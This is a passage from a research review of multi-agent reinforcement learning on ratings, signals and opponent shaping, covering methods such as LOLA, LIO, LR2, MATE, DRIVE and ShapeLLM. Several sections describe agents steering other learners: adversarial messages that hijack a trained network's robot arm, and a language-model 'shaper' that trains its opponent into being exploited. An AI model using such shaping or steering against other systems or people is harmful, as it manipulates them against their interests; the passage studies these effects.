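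None of these runs reached 100 per cent, and neither did another set that began with a perfectly informative code. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the sender's experiments. Because any message might be random, the receiver responds cautiously, with an action closer to 0.5 than the message would otherwise justify. The sender learns to compensate by exaggerating in extreme states, and neighbouring extreme states end up sharing a message. When the sender reduced the randomness of its choices very slowly, it nearly always found the fully informative code.

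Calvano and colleagues prove that learning does not converge to any of the equilibria that Sobel and Crawford described if the sender's bias is larger than half the gap between neighbouring states, or 0.025 with 21 states. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states permanently share one or a few messages, while the messages for lower states keep changing. In each of these lower states, the sender wants a slightly higher action, so it learns to use the message of a slightly higher state. The lowest message gradually falls out of use until the sender sends it only in random experiments. The receiver can then infer nothing about the state from it and responds with about 0.5. This suits the sender in states near the middle, so it starts using the message there, and the cycle continues.

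The meaning of the words keeps changing, but at any given moment the receiver can learn a lot from them. Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the original model. This part of the result rests on simulations at two levels of bias, whereas the failure to settle has been proved. It also depends on the receiver recognising each new exaggeration as soon as it appears. A receiver that took a few hundred rounds to notice that "good" had come to mean "mediocre" would make many mistakes in the meantime.

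Calvano and colleagues extend their proofs to a receiver that learns faster than the sender. If the receiver learns more slowly, they conjecture that the sender would adjust to outdated responses, and communication could become less informative or collapse into babbling. They also cite simulations by Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan in which sender and receiver both learn by reinforcement and still exchange substantial information, so the receiver does not always need to respond perfectly. But agents that rate one another usually learn at similar speeds, so the proofs do not cover them.

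The sender also needs a stake in what the receiver does. In the model of Calvano and colleagues, the learning process depends on the sender's payoff rising immediately when the receiver responds better. Their Q-learner gives equal probability to messages that earn the same payoff. In the gossip game of Zhu and colleagues, a rater that learned this way would earn the same from either message, so it would end up sending "good" and "bad" equally often, whatever B had done, and honest reporting would break down.

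Raters that do have a stake may still settle on an arbitrary code, but a small change to the setup can prevent this. Calvano and colleagues tried adding some receivers that always take messages literally, or a small penalty for using a message against its ordinary meaning. In both cases the sender learned the ordinary meanings. Similarly, a few agents that always treat "bad" as bad might give the others a common starting point.

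### A receiver that learns by reinforcement

In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) studied a reinforcement learner that receives a message from another agent with every observation. The message is useless in principle, because it depends only on the state of the environment, which the learner can already see in full, and it affects neither the learner's rewards nor what happens next. The rule that produces the messages stays fixed throughout training.

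Their first result is that such messages have no influence on a tabular learner (one that stores a separate entry for each combination of state and message) if it starts out treating all messages alike. Imagine two copies of C that learn in identical environments. In a certain state, the first copy always receives "good" and the second always receives "bad", so each copy uses only one of the two entries for that state. The two entries start out equal, and the same actions earn the same rewards in both environments, so both entries change in the same way. The copies therefore behave identically throughout training.

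Their second result covers any learner guaranteed to find the best policy in a fixed environment. An environment with useless messages is still fixed, so the guarantee applies, and the learner ends up with the same return it would have earned without the messages. The sender may delay this considerably but can't prevent it.

Neither result holds for neural networks. Lu and colleagues trained networks on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on a small version of the video game Breakout. The networks earned much lower rewards when they received messages designed to harm them than when the messages were random or blank, and they learned faster when the messages were designed to help.

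Lu and colleagues could also steer a network after training. In one task, a network learned to move a robot arm to a blue target while it received messages chosen to make it controllable later. After training, the sender used new messages to direct the arm to a different target of its choice. It controlled the arm almost as well as an agent trained to move the arm directly, although it had never practised on that particular network.

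The difference lies in how the learner stores what it knows. A table has a separate entry for each observation, so updating one leaves the others unchanged. A neural network uses the same parameters for every observation, so an update after one state also changes its behaviour in others. The message is part of the network's input and affects which states it treats as similar. A sender can therefore choose messages so that what the network learns in one state reinforces or undoes what it learns in another.

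Measurements in the pole-balancing task fit this explanation. With harmful messages, the changes the network made after early steps of an attempt conflicted with those it made after late steps, whereas with helpful messages the two tended to point in the same direction. The second theorem doesn't rule out harm to such a network, because the network isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

In experiments on ratings, a change in the audience's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the ratings inform the audience. Garrido-Merchán recommends checking both that messages depend on what the sender knows and that the receiver's actions depend on the messages. The messages that moved the robot arm to the wrong target would pass both checks, so experiments also need to compare what the audience earns with and without the channel.

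### When others act on ratings

Unlike with the messages in these experiments, C can learn from a rating about something it did not see. In the donation game, though, the rating matters to C because other agents also act on ratings.

Suppose that, among the agents C will meet, a share s help only those in good standing and the rest ignore ratings. If B has a good label, Geng and colleagues' condition applies with s in place of q, so at the usual payoffs C does better by helping if s is above about 0.22. If B has a bad label, C can refuse and keep its good standing, so it saves the point with no further loss.

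The same action now has different consequences after "good" and after "bad", which Lu and colleagues ruled out. Even a tabular learner will start to treat the two labels differently if it also observes its own label and can connect a refusal now with the loss that follows. If s is below 0.22, refusing is better after either label, and C learns to ignore ratings like everyone else. A population of learners that begins by ignoring ratings may therefore never heed them, even though everyone would do better in some equilibria with public gossip.

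Above the threshold, C should heed B's label even if it is false, because the label still predicts how others will treat C. If A lied and B did help, C still saves a point by refusing B, since the agents that believed A will not hold the refusal against C.

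## Learning which ratings change another agent's behaviour

Even if B responds to ratings, A still has to find out which ratings make B more helpful. Trial and error is badly suited to this, because A gets its reward only after B has changed its policy.

### Why the reward comes too late

Many reinforcement learners collect experience for a whole episode and update their policies only when it ends. Suppose A and B play episodes of 20 steps, B's reward falls whenever A calls it bad, and B does not look at ratings while it plays. If A calls B bad after a refusal, B's policy stays the same until the episode ends, so A gets as much help in the remaining steps as if it had called B good. Both ratings therefore lead to the same return on average, and A's expected policy-gradient update is zero. B may help more in the next episode, but A's algorithm then credits the extra reward to A's actions in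 that episode.

A could add up its rewards over several episodes instead. But with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives 20 steps later counts as only 0.12, and one round of ratings usually changes B's policy very little.

An example shows how little. As before, B loses two points for each bad rating and one point for helping, and its help is worth five points to A. Let φ be the probability that A calls a refusal bad, and p the probability that B helps. The expected rewards per encounter are

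V_A = 5p and V_B = −p − 2φ(1 − p).

B does better by helping if φ is above 0.5. Suppose that p starts at 0.5 and depends on a single parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that B follows its exact gradient with a learning rate of 1. If φ is 0.5, B is indifferent and its policy doesn't change. If A raises φ to 0.6, B's next update raises p to about 0.5125, which earns A an extra 0.06 points per encounter.

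A would struggle to notice this. It gets either five points or nothing each time, so it would need about 13,000 encounters under each rating rule to distinguish the difference from chance. But if A persists for 100 such updates, B helps about 94 per cent of the time, and A earns 2.2 points more per encounter than at the start.

### Calculating the target's next update

Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known early method. Applied to the example, it has three steps:

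1. A works out the update that B is about to make, η · ∂V_B/∂θ, where η is B's learning rate.
2. A calculates its own expected return as if B had already made that update.
3. A differentiates this return with respect to φ, taking into account that B's update depends on φ.

To a first approximation, the third step adds one term to A's ordinary gradient:

η · (∂V_A/∂θ) · (∂²V_B/∂φ∂θ).

The first of the two derivatives measures how much a change in B's policy is worth to A, which is 1.25 in the example. The second measures how A's ratings affect the direction in which B learns, which is 0.5. A's gradient is their product, 0.625, instead of zero, so A starts to report more refusals without needing to detect the small gain in its own rewards. This product has the same form as each term in the earlier formula for a rater's gain. LOLA calculates the effect of A's rule on B from B's learning rule.

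In Foerster and colleagues' work, agents influenced one another through ordinary moves in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than through ratings. Independent learners reliably end in mutual defection in that game, but pairs of LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out three weaknesses of LOLA. The shaper has to know how its opponent learns, the second derivatives are noisy when agents estimate them from samples, and the method considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's updates. This third weakness could make a rater stop too early. If the extra reports took 0.1 points from A per encounter, a LOLA agent would stop sending them because they bring in only 0.06 points after one update, even though they bring in 2.2 points after a hundred.

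Later methods learn from the opponent's actual updates. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) treats a long series of episodes as a single game. An inner agent plays each episode, and an outer agent chooses the inner agent's policy for the next one. The outer agent's return covers many of the opponent's updates, so the outer agent can learn to accept early losses for later gains. It does not need to know the opponent's learning rule. SHAPER (2024) merges the inner and outer agents into one recurrent neural network whose memory carries over between episodes.

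### Learning to give incentives

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Jiachen Yang and colleagues gave each agent an ordinary policy and a second function that uses the agent's observations and the other agents' actions to set a reward for each of them. The others add these rewards to their own. Such a reward is a rating that the target cannot ignore, because the target's algorithm maximizes the total.

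The method, LIO, trains the second function over two episodes. In the first, A rewards B for some of its actions, and B updates its policy. In the second, B follows its new policy, and A records its own earnings from the environment. A then works backwards to find how each reward it gave contributed to those earnings.

A can do this because B's update follows a known formula, in which the return after an action determines how much more likely that action becomes. If A had rewarded B's help slightly more, B would have become slightly more likely to help again. The second episode provides an estimate of how much B's help is worth to A, and multiplying this by the reward's effect on B's likelihood of helping gives the gradient for A's rewards. The first episode could not provide that estimate because B was still using its old policy. Like LOLA, LIO requires A to know or estimate B's policy and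 learning rule.

### Two policies in each agent

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adapted this procedure to agents that rate each other. In its method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), the agents have to learn an assessment rule, whereas most earlier work on reputation among reinforcement learners gave them one.

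In the main experiments, 400 agents occupy a square grid whose opposite edges join up, so that every agent has four neighbours. In each round, an agent either helps all four or refuses all four. Two neighbours who help each other earn 1 each, and two who refuse earn 0. If only one helps, the helper gets S and the other gets T. With T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, this is the two-way donation game from the first section, with b = 1.3 and c = 0.3.

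Each agent has two small neural networks. The first, the dilemma policy, takes the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours, and decides whether to help. The second, the evaluation policy, takes the neighbours' latest actions and the ratings that have reached the agent, and gives each neighbour a rating. An agent's reputation P runs from 0 to 1 and is a running average:

new P = α · old P + (1 − α) · (average of the neighbours' latest ratings).

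The parameter α determines how slowly reputations change. At α = 0.9, for example, a perfect reputation would fall below 0.5 after seven rounds of only zeros.

If r is an agent's payoff from the games in a round, its dilemma policy trains on the reward

βr + (1 − β)Pr.

With β = 0.5, an agent with P = 1 trains on its full payoff, and one with P = 0 trains on half of it. If all four of B's neighbours help, B earns 4 points by helping them and 5.2 by refusing. But once refusing has lowered its reputation to P = 0, its training reward for refusing is only 2.6, so B learns to help. The ratings change B's behaviour because its designers made its training reward depend on its reputation, even though its payoffs in the game stay the same.

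Training follows the same order as in LIO. All agents first update their dilemma policies, using rewards modified by their neighbours' ratings. They then play a new episode, and each rater uses it to update its evaluation policy. If a neighbour's action in the new episode came before a high return for the rater, the rater shifts its ratings in the direction that would have made that action more likely. The gradient runs through the neighbour's new policy, which depends on the earlier ratings.

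### What the raters are trained to maximize

The return in that last step does not consist of the rater's payoffs. Ren and colleagues define an evaluation reward, which they describe as a comparison between the rater's dealings with one neighbour and its average dealings with all of them. For rater i with four neighbours, the printed formula is

Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − rᵢ/4),

where rᵢⱼ is what i earned from neighbour j and rᵢ is what it earned from all four together.

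This sum is always zero. Suppose the rater helps, and three of its four neighbours help it while the fourth refuses. The rater earns 1, 1, 1 and −0.3, an average of 0.675. The differences from the average are 0.325 three times and −0.975 once, which add up to zero. The preprint and the conference version contain the same formula.

Taken literally, the formula would give raters no reason to prefer helpful neighbours to unhelpful ones. But the trained raters consistently gave low ratings to agents that refused, so the program probably computes something else. The description is most naturally read as saying that the program uses each difference separately to train the rating of one neighbour. If B's help then earned A one more point, A's average would rise by a quarter of a point and B's difference from that average would rise by three quarters, so A would have a reason to rate B in a way that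 makes B more helpful. The published text does not confirm this reading.

The program also penalises raters for disagreeing with one another. For each neighbour, it takes the difference between the rater's rating of that neighbour and the rating given by each of the neighbour's other neighbours, squares the differences and adds them up. It then multiplies the total by a parameter μ. If A gives B 0.2 and B's other three neighbours give it 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the squared differences add up to 1.34, so A's penalty is 0.27 points at μ = 0.2. The penalty affects only the evaluation policy.

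Ren and colleagues tried six values of μ between 0 and 1. Cooperation was highest at μ = 0.2 for every level of temptation they tested. In the hardest case, T = 1.37, it was lowest at μ = 1, when agreement counted as much as the evaluation reward. A little pressure to agree probably helps because B's reputation is an average, so contradictory ratings leave it near the middle whatever B does. Too much pressure can make a rater copy the others instead of responding to what B did.

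Penalising disagreement is safer on the grid than elsewhere because B treats all its neighbours alike, so they have all seen the same behaviour and have no good reason to disagree. If B could help three neighbours and refuse A, the penalty would push A to give B a good rating along with everyone else.

### Observing ratings and being rewarded for them

Ren and colleagues trained each population for 10,000 episodes of 20 rounds and repeated every experiment five times. They compared LR2 with two simpler designs. In one, agents saw their neighbours' past actions but there were no ratings. In the other, agents learned to give ratings and saw their own and their neighbours' reputations, but β was 1, so reputations did not affect rewards. The table shows how often agents helped at the end of training.

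| Game | T | S | No ratings | Ratings only observed | Ratings also change rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Snowdrift | 1.3 | 0.3 | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.7 | −0.3 | 28% | 99% | 100% |

Snowdrift and Stag Hunt are milder dilemmas than the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent does better by helping if the other refuses in Snowdrift, or if the other helps in Stag Hunt. In both games, seeing the ratings was enough for agents to cooperate. It was nearly enough in the easier version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the benefit of help is eleven times its cost. In the harder version, where the benefit is just over four times the cost, cooperation was 98 per cent when ratings entered the reward and zero when agents could only observe them.

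The strong effect of ratings in that game therefore depends on the rated agents being built to value their reputation. In a further test, Ren and colleagues replaced some of the agents with others that pursued only their payoffs from the game. At T = 1.3, cooperation fell from 82 to 35 per cent when these agents made up a tenth of the population, and to zero when they made up three tenths. Building agents to respond to each other's incentives also exposes them to manipulation, a problem that Chelărescu (2021) examines in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

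The learned ratings penalised refusal more strongly than they rewarded help. At the end of training, agents that refused had average reputations below 0.1 at every level of temptation, while agents that helped had only about 0.75 in the hardest case. Refusal spread early in training, before the ratings distinguished helping from refusing. Once raters began to tell the two apart, helping began to earn higher training rewards than refusing, and cooperation recovered.

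Agents also had to keep experimenting until the ratings became informative. The program normally gives them a gradually shrinking bonus for varied behaviour. Without the bonus, cooperation at T = 1.3 reached only 16 per cent instead of 82, probably because agents settled on refusing before the ratings were informative.

### How much the targets have to care

The weight β had a large effect. In the appendix by Ren and colleagues, cooperation at T = 1.3 fell from 98 per cent at β = 0.5 to 82 per cent at 0.6 and 15 per cent at 0.7. A rough calculation accounts for most of this. Suppose k of an agent's four neighbours help. If the agent helps too, it earns k + (4 − k)S. If it refuses, it earns kT. Let helpers have a reputation of 0.75 and refusers a reputation of zero, close to the values that the raters learned. The agent's training reward is then higher for helping if

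[β + 0.75(1 − β)] · [k + (4 − k)S] > βkT.

With S = −0.33, the value in the main text's experiments at these temptations, the condition gives the following numbers.

| β | T | Helping neighbours needed | Cooperation in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 3 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 3 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 1.30 | 3 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 1.37 | 4 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1.30 | 4 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | More than 4 | 0% |

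Cooperation was common where three helpful neighbours were enough to make helping pay, rare where it took all four, and absent where even four were too few. The calculation suggests that cooperation declined at high temptation simply because the ratings, though accurate enough, carried too little weight in the reward. Ren and colleagues instead attribute the decline to agents' difficulty in identifying cooperators, but at T = 1.37 cooperators still had reputations of about 0.75, while refusers stayed below 0.1.

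The need for three helpful neighbours also explains why helpers survived in clusters. Ren and colleagues found that agents that refused took over much of the grid at first, while small groups of helpers survived and later expanded. They consider this clustering part of why LR2 works.

It cannot be essential, though, because LR2 did better in populations without a grid. When each agent played one or four opponents from the whole population in a round, cooperation was 98 or 99 per cent at every temptation from 1.30 to 1.37. On the grid, under what appear to be the same settings, it fell from 82 to 15 per cent over that range. The number of opponents mattered more. With eight per round, cooperation was at most 1 per cent, with or without a grid. The calculation above does not predict this collapse, since an agent needs about the same share of helpful opponents as with fewer opponents. Ren and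 colleagues suggest that large sets of opponents dilute the effect of reputation.

The appendix also tests whether learned ratings are better than fixed ones. Ren and colleagues imposed four assessment rules on the same kind of learners, including the three from the first section. Image scoring did almost as well as LR2, with cooperation of 80 per cent against 82 at a temptation of T = 1.30, and 11 per cent against 15 at T = 1.37. Simple standing produced less cooperation than LR2 at the lower temptation (52 per cent) but more at the higher one (37 per cent). Stern judging produced none. These comparisons assume β = 0.6, which matches the LR2 figures in most of the appendix.

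So the raters learned a rule that resembles image scoring and works about as well, which is still an achievement because nobody told them that refusing was bad. But this doesn't show whether a single rater benefits from rating well. B's reputation is an average over four raters, so with β = 0.5, A's rating can change the share of B's own payoff that B trains on by at most 12.5 percentage points. B also cannot help A without helping its other three neighbours, so they would gain as much from A's ratings as A does. A might do nearly as well if it rated at random while the others rated carefully. Ren and colleagues changed the whole population's design at once, so their results show that rating benefits a group whose members all do it.

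### When a good reputation makes losses larger

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object to how LR2 combines reputation with payoffs. Multiplying the two increases a well-regarded agent's losses as well as its gains. An agent that helps and gets nothing in return therefore receives a stronger signal against helping if it has a good reputation.

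Suppose that helping lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 and β is 0.5. An agent with the best possible reputation trains on the full loss of 0.1. The amount that an agent with a worse reputation trains on depends on the reputation scale. LR2's scale runs from 0 to 1, but Song and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1 and state LR2's formula in terms of it.

| Reputation | Training reward, scale 0 to 1 | Training reward, scale −1 to 1 |
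|---|---|---|
| Best | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Middle | −0.075 | −0.05 |
| Worst | −0.05 | 0 |

On either scale, the training reward is never worse than the real loss. But only a bad reputation reduces the loss, so helping lowers the training reward least for the agents with the worst reputations. On the wider scale, an agent with a reputation of −1 also trains on a reward of zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing from its payoffs while its reputation stays there. If Song and colleagues tested LR2 without converting the reputations, their version had this flaw, which the original does not.

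The objection also matters more in the donation game of Song and colleagues than on the grid. On the grid, an agent's payoff for a round is the total from four games. At T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, a helper with one helpful neighbour gets 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1, which is positive, so a good reputation increases its reward. Only a helper whose four neighbours all refuse makes a loss. In the donation game, agents meet in pairs and one of them is the donor. A donor that helps always makes a loss in that step, and any benefit comes later. A good reputation therefore increases the immediate loss from each act of help, although it also increases the value of help the agent receives later.

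Song and colleagues report that LR2 performed poorly in their harder donation games. To make one comparison fairer to LR2, they set the benefit to 0.5 and the cost to 0.1. Their own method, COOPER, which adds no reputation term to the reward, still produced more cooperation. This is consistent with their diagnosis but does not establish it, because COOPER differs from LR2 in many other ways. A direct test would change only the formula. For example, the designers could add a bonus for a good reputation instead of multiplying by reputation, so that an agent that lost 0.1 would always be better off with a good reputation than with a bad one.

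### Shaping between language models

The methods so far use small networks that learn from scratch. In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of opponent shaping between agents based on large language models. They used the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

Two copies of the model play a repeated game by producing one token per round, such as "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect. One copy, the naive learner, sees the rules and the previous round. It updates its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds as if its opponent were a fixed part of the environment. The other copy, the shaper, updates only after a trial of five episodes, to maximize its total reward over all of them. That total includes the effects of its play on the naive learner's updates. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of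 how often each outcome has occurred in the trial. From these counts it can infer how the opponent is changing, without access to the opponent's parameters.

This method, ShapeLLM, adapts Model-Free Opponent Shaping and SHAPER to language models, which lack the recurrent memory that SHAPER relies on. The table gives average rewards per round after training, with the shaper's reward first in each pair.

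| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 and −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 and 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperative shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 and 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection. Against a shaper, the naive learner kept cooperating while the shaper nearly always defected, and it earned less than it would have from mutual defection. To bring this about, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, stayed for a while at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced its cooperation further. The opponent probably kept cooperating because it had almost stopped trying to defect, so it had little experience of how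 much more it would earn by defecting.

The same technique can benefit both sides. In Stag Hunt, where both agents do best if they coordinate on the riskier option, 90 per cent of runs without a shaper settled on the safe but poorer one. With a shaper, all runs reached the better outcome. For the last row of the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. It then taught an opponent with ordinary rewards to cooperate.

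These results held for opponents that began with different tendencies to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 whether its opponent initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. In a control experiment, an agent that received a summary of past play but was trained in the ordinary way did not shape its opponent. The evidence is limited to one small model, games with two moves, and opponents that did not try to shape the other agent in return.

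The agents exchanged no messages. The program penalized anything other than a permitted move as illegal, so the shaper could influence its opponent only through its own moves. Each move immediately changed the opponent's reward, which calling the opponent "bad" would not have done. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether language would strengthen or weaken shaping.

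## Peer rewards, tokens and public disapproval

In LIO and LR2, raters learn which ratings work. Designers can instead fix the rule in advance by deciding when A sends a signal, how much it adds to or subtracts from B's reward, and whether B can respond.

Unlike cheap talk, such a signal enters B's reward directly, so B can't ignore it. If a fixed rule determines A's signals, A can't drift into sending random ones either. As in LR2, B's designers have to build B to accept the signal, and the points usually exist only in B's training reward.

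### From gifts to peer evaluations

In an early version of peer rewards, Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra action that rewards another agent and let them decide when to use it. Gifting has the timing problem described in the last section, because the giver benefits only after the recipient has changed its policy.

PED-DQN, a method from the same year, makes the evaluation automatic. As Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, agents exchange evaluations and gradually reshape their rewards in response. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, explain that each signal is proportional to the sender's temporal-difference error,

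r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation),

where r is its latest reward and V is its estimate of the discounted return from a given situation. The error measures how much better things went than the agent expected. If A gets four points where it expected three, and its prospects are otherwise as it thought, the error is 1.

A can therefore rate others without a definition of cooperation. But A can't tell from the error who was responsible. According to Gemp and colleagues, A gives the same average gift to everyone in its group, so an agent that did nothing receives as much as one that helped. Hostallero and colleagues designed the method for agents with separate reward functions but some willingness to cooperate.

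### Thanks that the target can reject

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, let the target answer. Their method, MATE, uses tokens of a fixed value x:

1. If A's error is zero or higher, A sends a token to every neighbour.
2. Each neighbour adds x to its own latest reward and recalculates its error. It answers +x if the result is zero or higher, and −x if it is negative.
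3. A adds two numbers to its reward: the largest token it received from others and the lowest answer to its own.

Because only the lowest answer counts, three contented neighbours can't outvote one that A has harmed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Phan and colleagues used, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose a token is worth x = 1, and B defects while A cooperates. B has done well, so it sends A a token. This raises A's reward to −2, which is still worse than A expected, so A sends back −1. B then trains on 0 − 1 = −1. If both cooperate, each receives a token and a positive response, and trains on −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating is therefore two points better than defecting.

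Against a defector, however, defecting can still be better. An agent that expects −2 and gets −2 has an error of zero, so two defectors that both expect −2 would send each other tokens until they came to expect the tokens too. Until then, each would train on a reward of 0, while one that switched to cooperating would train on −2.

In the experiments, MATE agents escaped mutual defection anyway. Their joint rewards in this game were among the highest, along with those of LIO and LOLA. Phan and colleagues took the LIO and LOLA results from the original papers. They ran ordinary learners and two versions of gifting 20 times each, and these ended in mutual defection. So did a version of MATE in which agents compared their latest reward with their past average and ignored the future.

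Phan and colleagues also tested two more complex games. In Coin, an agent earns one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that agent loses two. Agents using MATE earned the most in both the two-agent and four-agent versions. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and agents can temporarily disable one another with a beam. Most methods did equally well with six agents. With 12, results for the other methods improved at first and then declined as agents attacked one another over apples, while the gains with MATE lasted.

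The value of the token had to suit the game. In Coin with four agents, only a token value of x = 1 worked well. With larger values, one agent often learned to bribe the others to stay away while it collected the coins.

### Lost messages and broken rules

An exchange has four steps: A sends the token, B receives it, B replies and A receives the reply. Phan and colleagues let each step fail with the same probability. In Coin with four agents, cooperation began to fall at a failure rate of 10 per cent. But even at 80 per cent, at least half of the coins agents collected were their own colour, compared with 30 to 40 per cent under LIO. In Harvest with 12 agents, failure rates up to 40 per cent made little difference, but a rate of 80 per cent caused a large drop.

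If the steps fail independently, then at a failure rate of 80 per cent only one token in 25 arrives and about one exchange in 600 finishes. That seems too few to sustain cooperation, so the result for Coin deserves a closer look.

In another test, one agent broke the protocol. In Coin, the group earned less whichever part the agent skipped, and least when it skipped everything. In Harvest, breaking the protocol made no difference. Phan and colleagues attribute this to Harvest's local messages, which reach only agents within sight. But the deviator was also a quarter of the group in Coin and only a twelfth in Harvest. They reported the group's total reward, which doesn't show whether the deviator gained.

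### When payoffs change

A fixed token suits only a limited range of payoffs. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) derive the minimum token value x for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let R and P be the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and T and S the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim. The token value x must be at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3. In the game above, the minimum is 1. If every payoff doubles, the dilemma is the same, but the minimum rises to 2 and a token of 1 is too small.

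DRIVE replaces the token with a difference between rewards. When B does at least as well as it expected, it sends its latest reward to A. A subtracts this number from its own average reward and sends the result back. B then adds the result to B's reward, and A subtracts it from A's reward. If B defects in every round while A cooperates, B sends 0, A answers −3 − 0 = −3, and the two agents swap rewards. With this exchange, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, even if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number.

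The full swap happens only if B has exploited A all along. In general, the defector ends up with its victim's average reward. If A has usually earned −1 and B defects once, B trains on about −1, which is what it would have earned by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one unlucky round would not cause a large penalty, but this also means a DRIVE agent loses almost no reward by defecting occasionally.

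DRIVE can also penalise harmless success. Suppose A earns five points from its own work, B earns one, and neither affects the other. If only A sends its reward, B sends back the difference, −4, and A trains on one point instead of five. The experiments avoided this problem because all agents had the same task and opportunities.

With constant payoffs, agents using DRIVE and MATE cooperated about equally in Coin and Harvest. Altmann and colleagues then tested four ways of changing the payoffs over 4,000 training epochs: they grew fivefold, shrank to about 2 per cent of their original size, jumped to more than ten times that size, or rose and fell. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when payoffs came close to zero. MATE agents coped only with steady growth, and only in Harvest. In some other tests they did worse than agents without signals. LIO agents coped with all four changes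 in Coin with four agents but declined in the other games.

In MATE and DRIVE, a defector is penalised only through the reply to its own message, so it avoids the penalty if it sends nothing. The table gives the training reward of an agent whose partner cooperates and follows the protocol.

| Agent's behaviour | No signals | MATE, x = 1 | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and follows the protocol | −1 | 1 | −1 |
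| Defects and follows the protocol | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Defects and sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A MATE agent has a reason to take part, because cooperating and exchanging tokens earns more than silent defection. A DRIVE agent has no such reason, because the mutual adjustments between two cooperators are zero, although Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent forgoes the benefits of these adjustments. They also acknowledge that no scheme based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that defects and stays silent.

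In DRIVE, the rater A receives whatever its answer takes from B, which also rewards lying. If A claims an average of −13 instead of −3, it trains on ten more points and B on ten fewer. Altmann and colleagues recognise that false answers could penalise innocent agents. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), a review of methods in which agents reshape one another's rewards, described deception in such systems as important but unexplored.

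### Learning what the group disapproves of

Third parties learn nothing from the signals in MATE and DRIVE. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) made disapproval public. Its agents express disapproval by firing a beam at another agent. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps deducts ten points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps.

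In Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, every agent has access to a record of all the occasions when one agent could have hit another. The record includes what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent now sees. An agent earns a bonus α for firing when its classifier predicts punishment, and loses β for firing when it predicts none. Holding fire earns nothing. The model doesn't specify which behaviour deserves punishment.

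In one test, 16 agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. A berry was worth two points to agents that favoured its colour and one point to everyone else. Half the agents favoured red and half favoured green. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it occupied, so the group did best by planting a single colour. But planting took time that an agent could have spent eating. Agents took on the colour of whatever they had last planted and could turn grey when they ate, which made free riders easy to spot.

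Over 20 runs, agents with classifiers planted more uniformly than ordinary learners, and their leading colour covered more than half of the sites on average. They also earned more, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The classifiers raised earnings again in a second game, where apples grew well only if agents concentrated on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. Agents with classifiers fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from choosing different targets rather than from firing less.

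Groups did not always settle on a good norm. Some chose blue, which no agent favoured. With as many red berries instead, half the agents would have earned twice as much per berry and the other half the same as they did from blue. A group can settle on blue because agents fire more or less at random early in training. If agents that haven't planted blue happen to be hit slightly more often, the classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus strengthens it.

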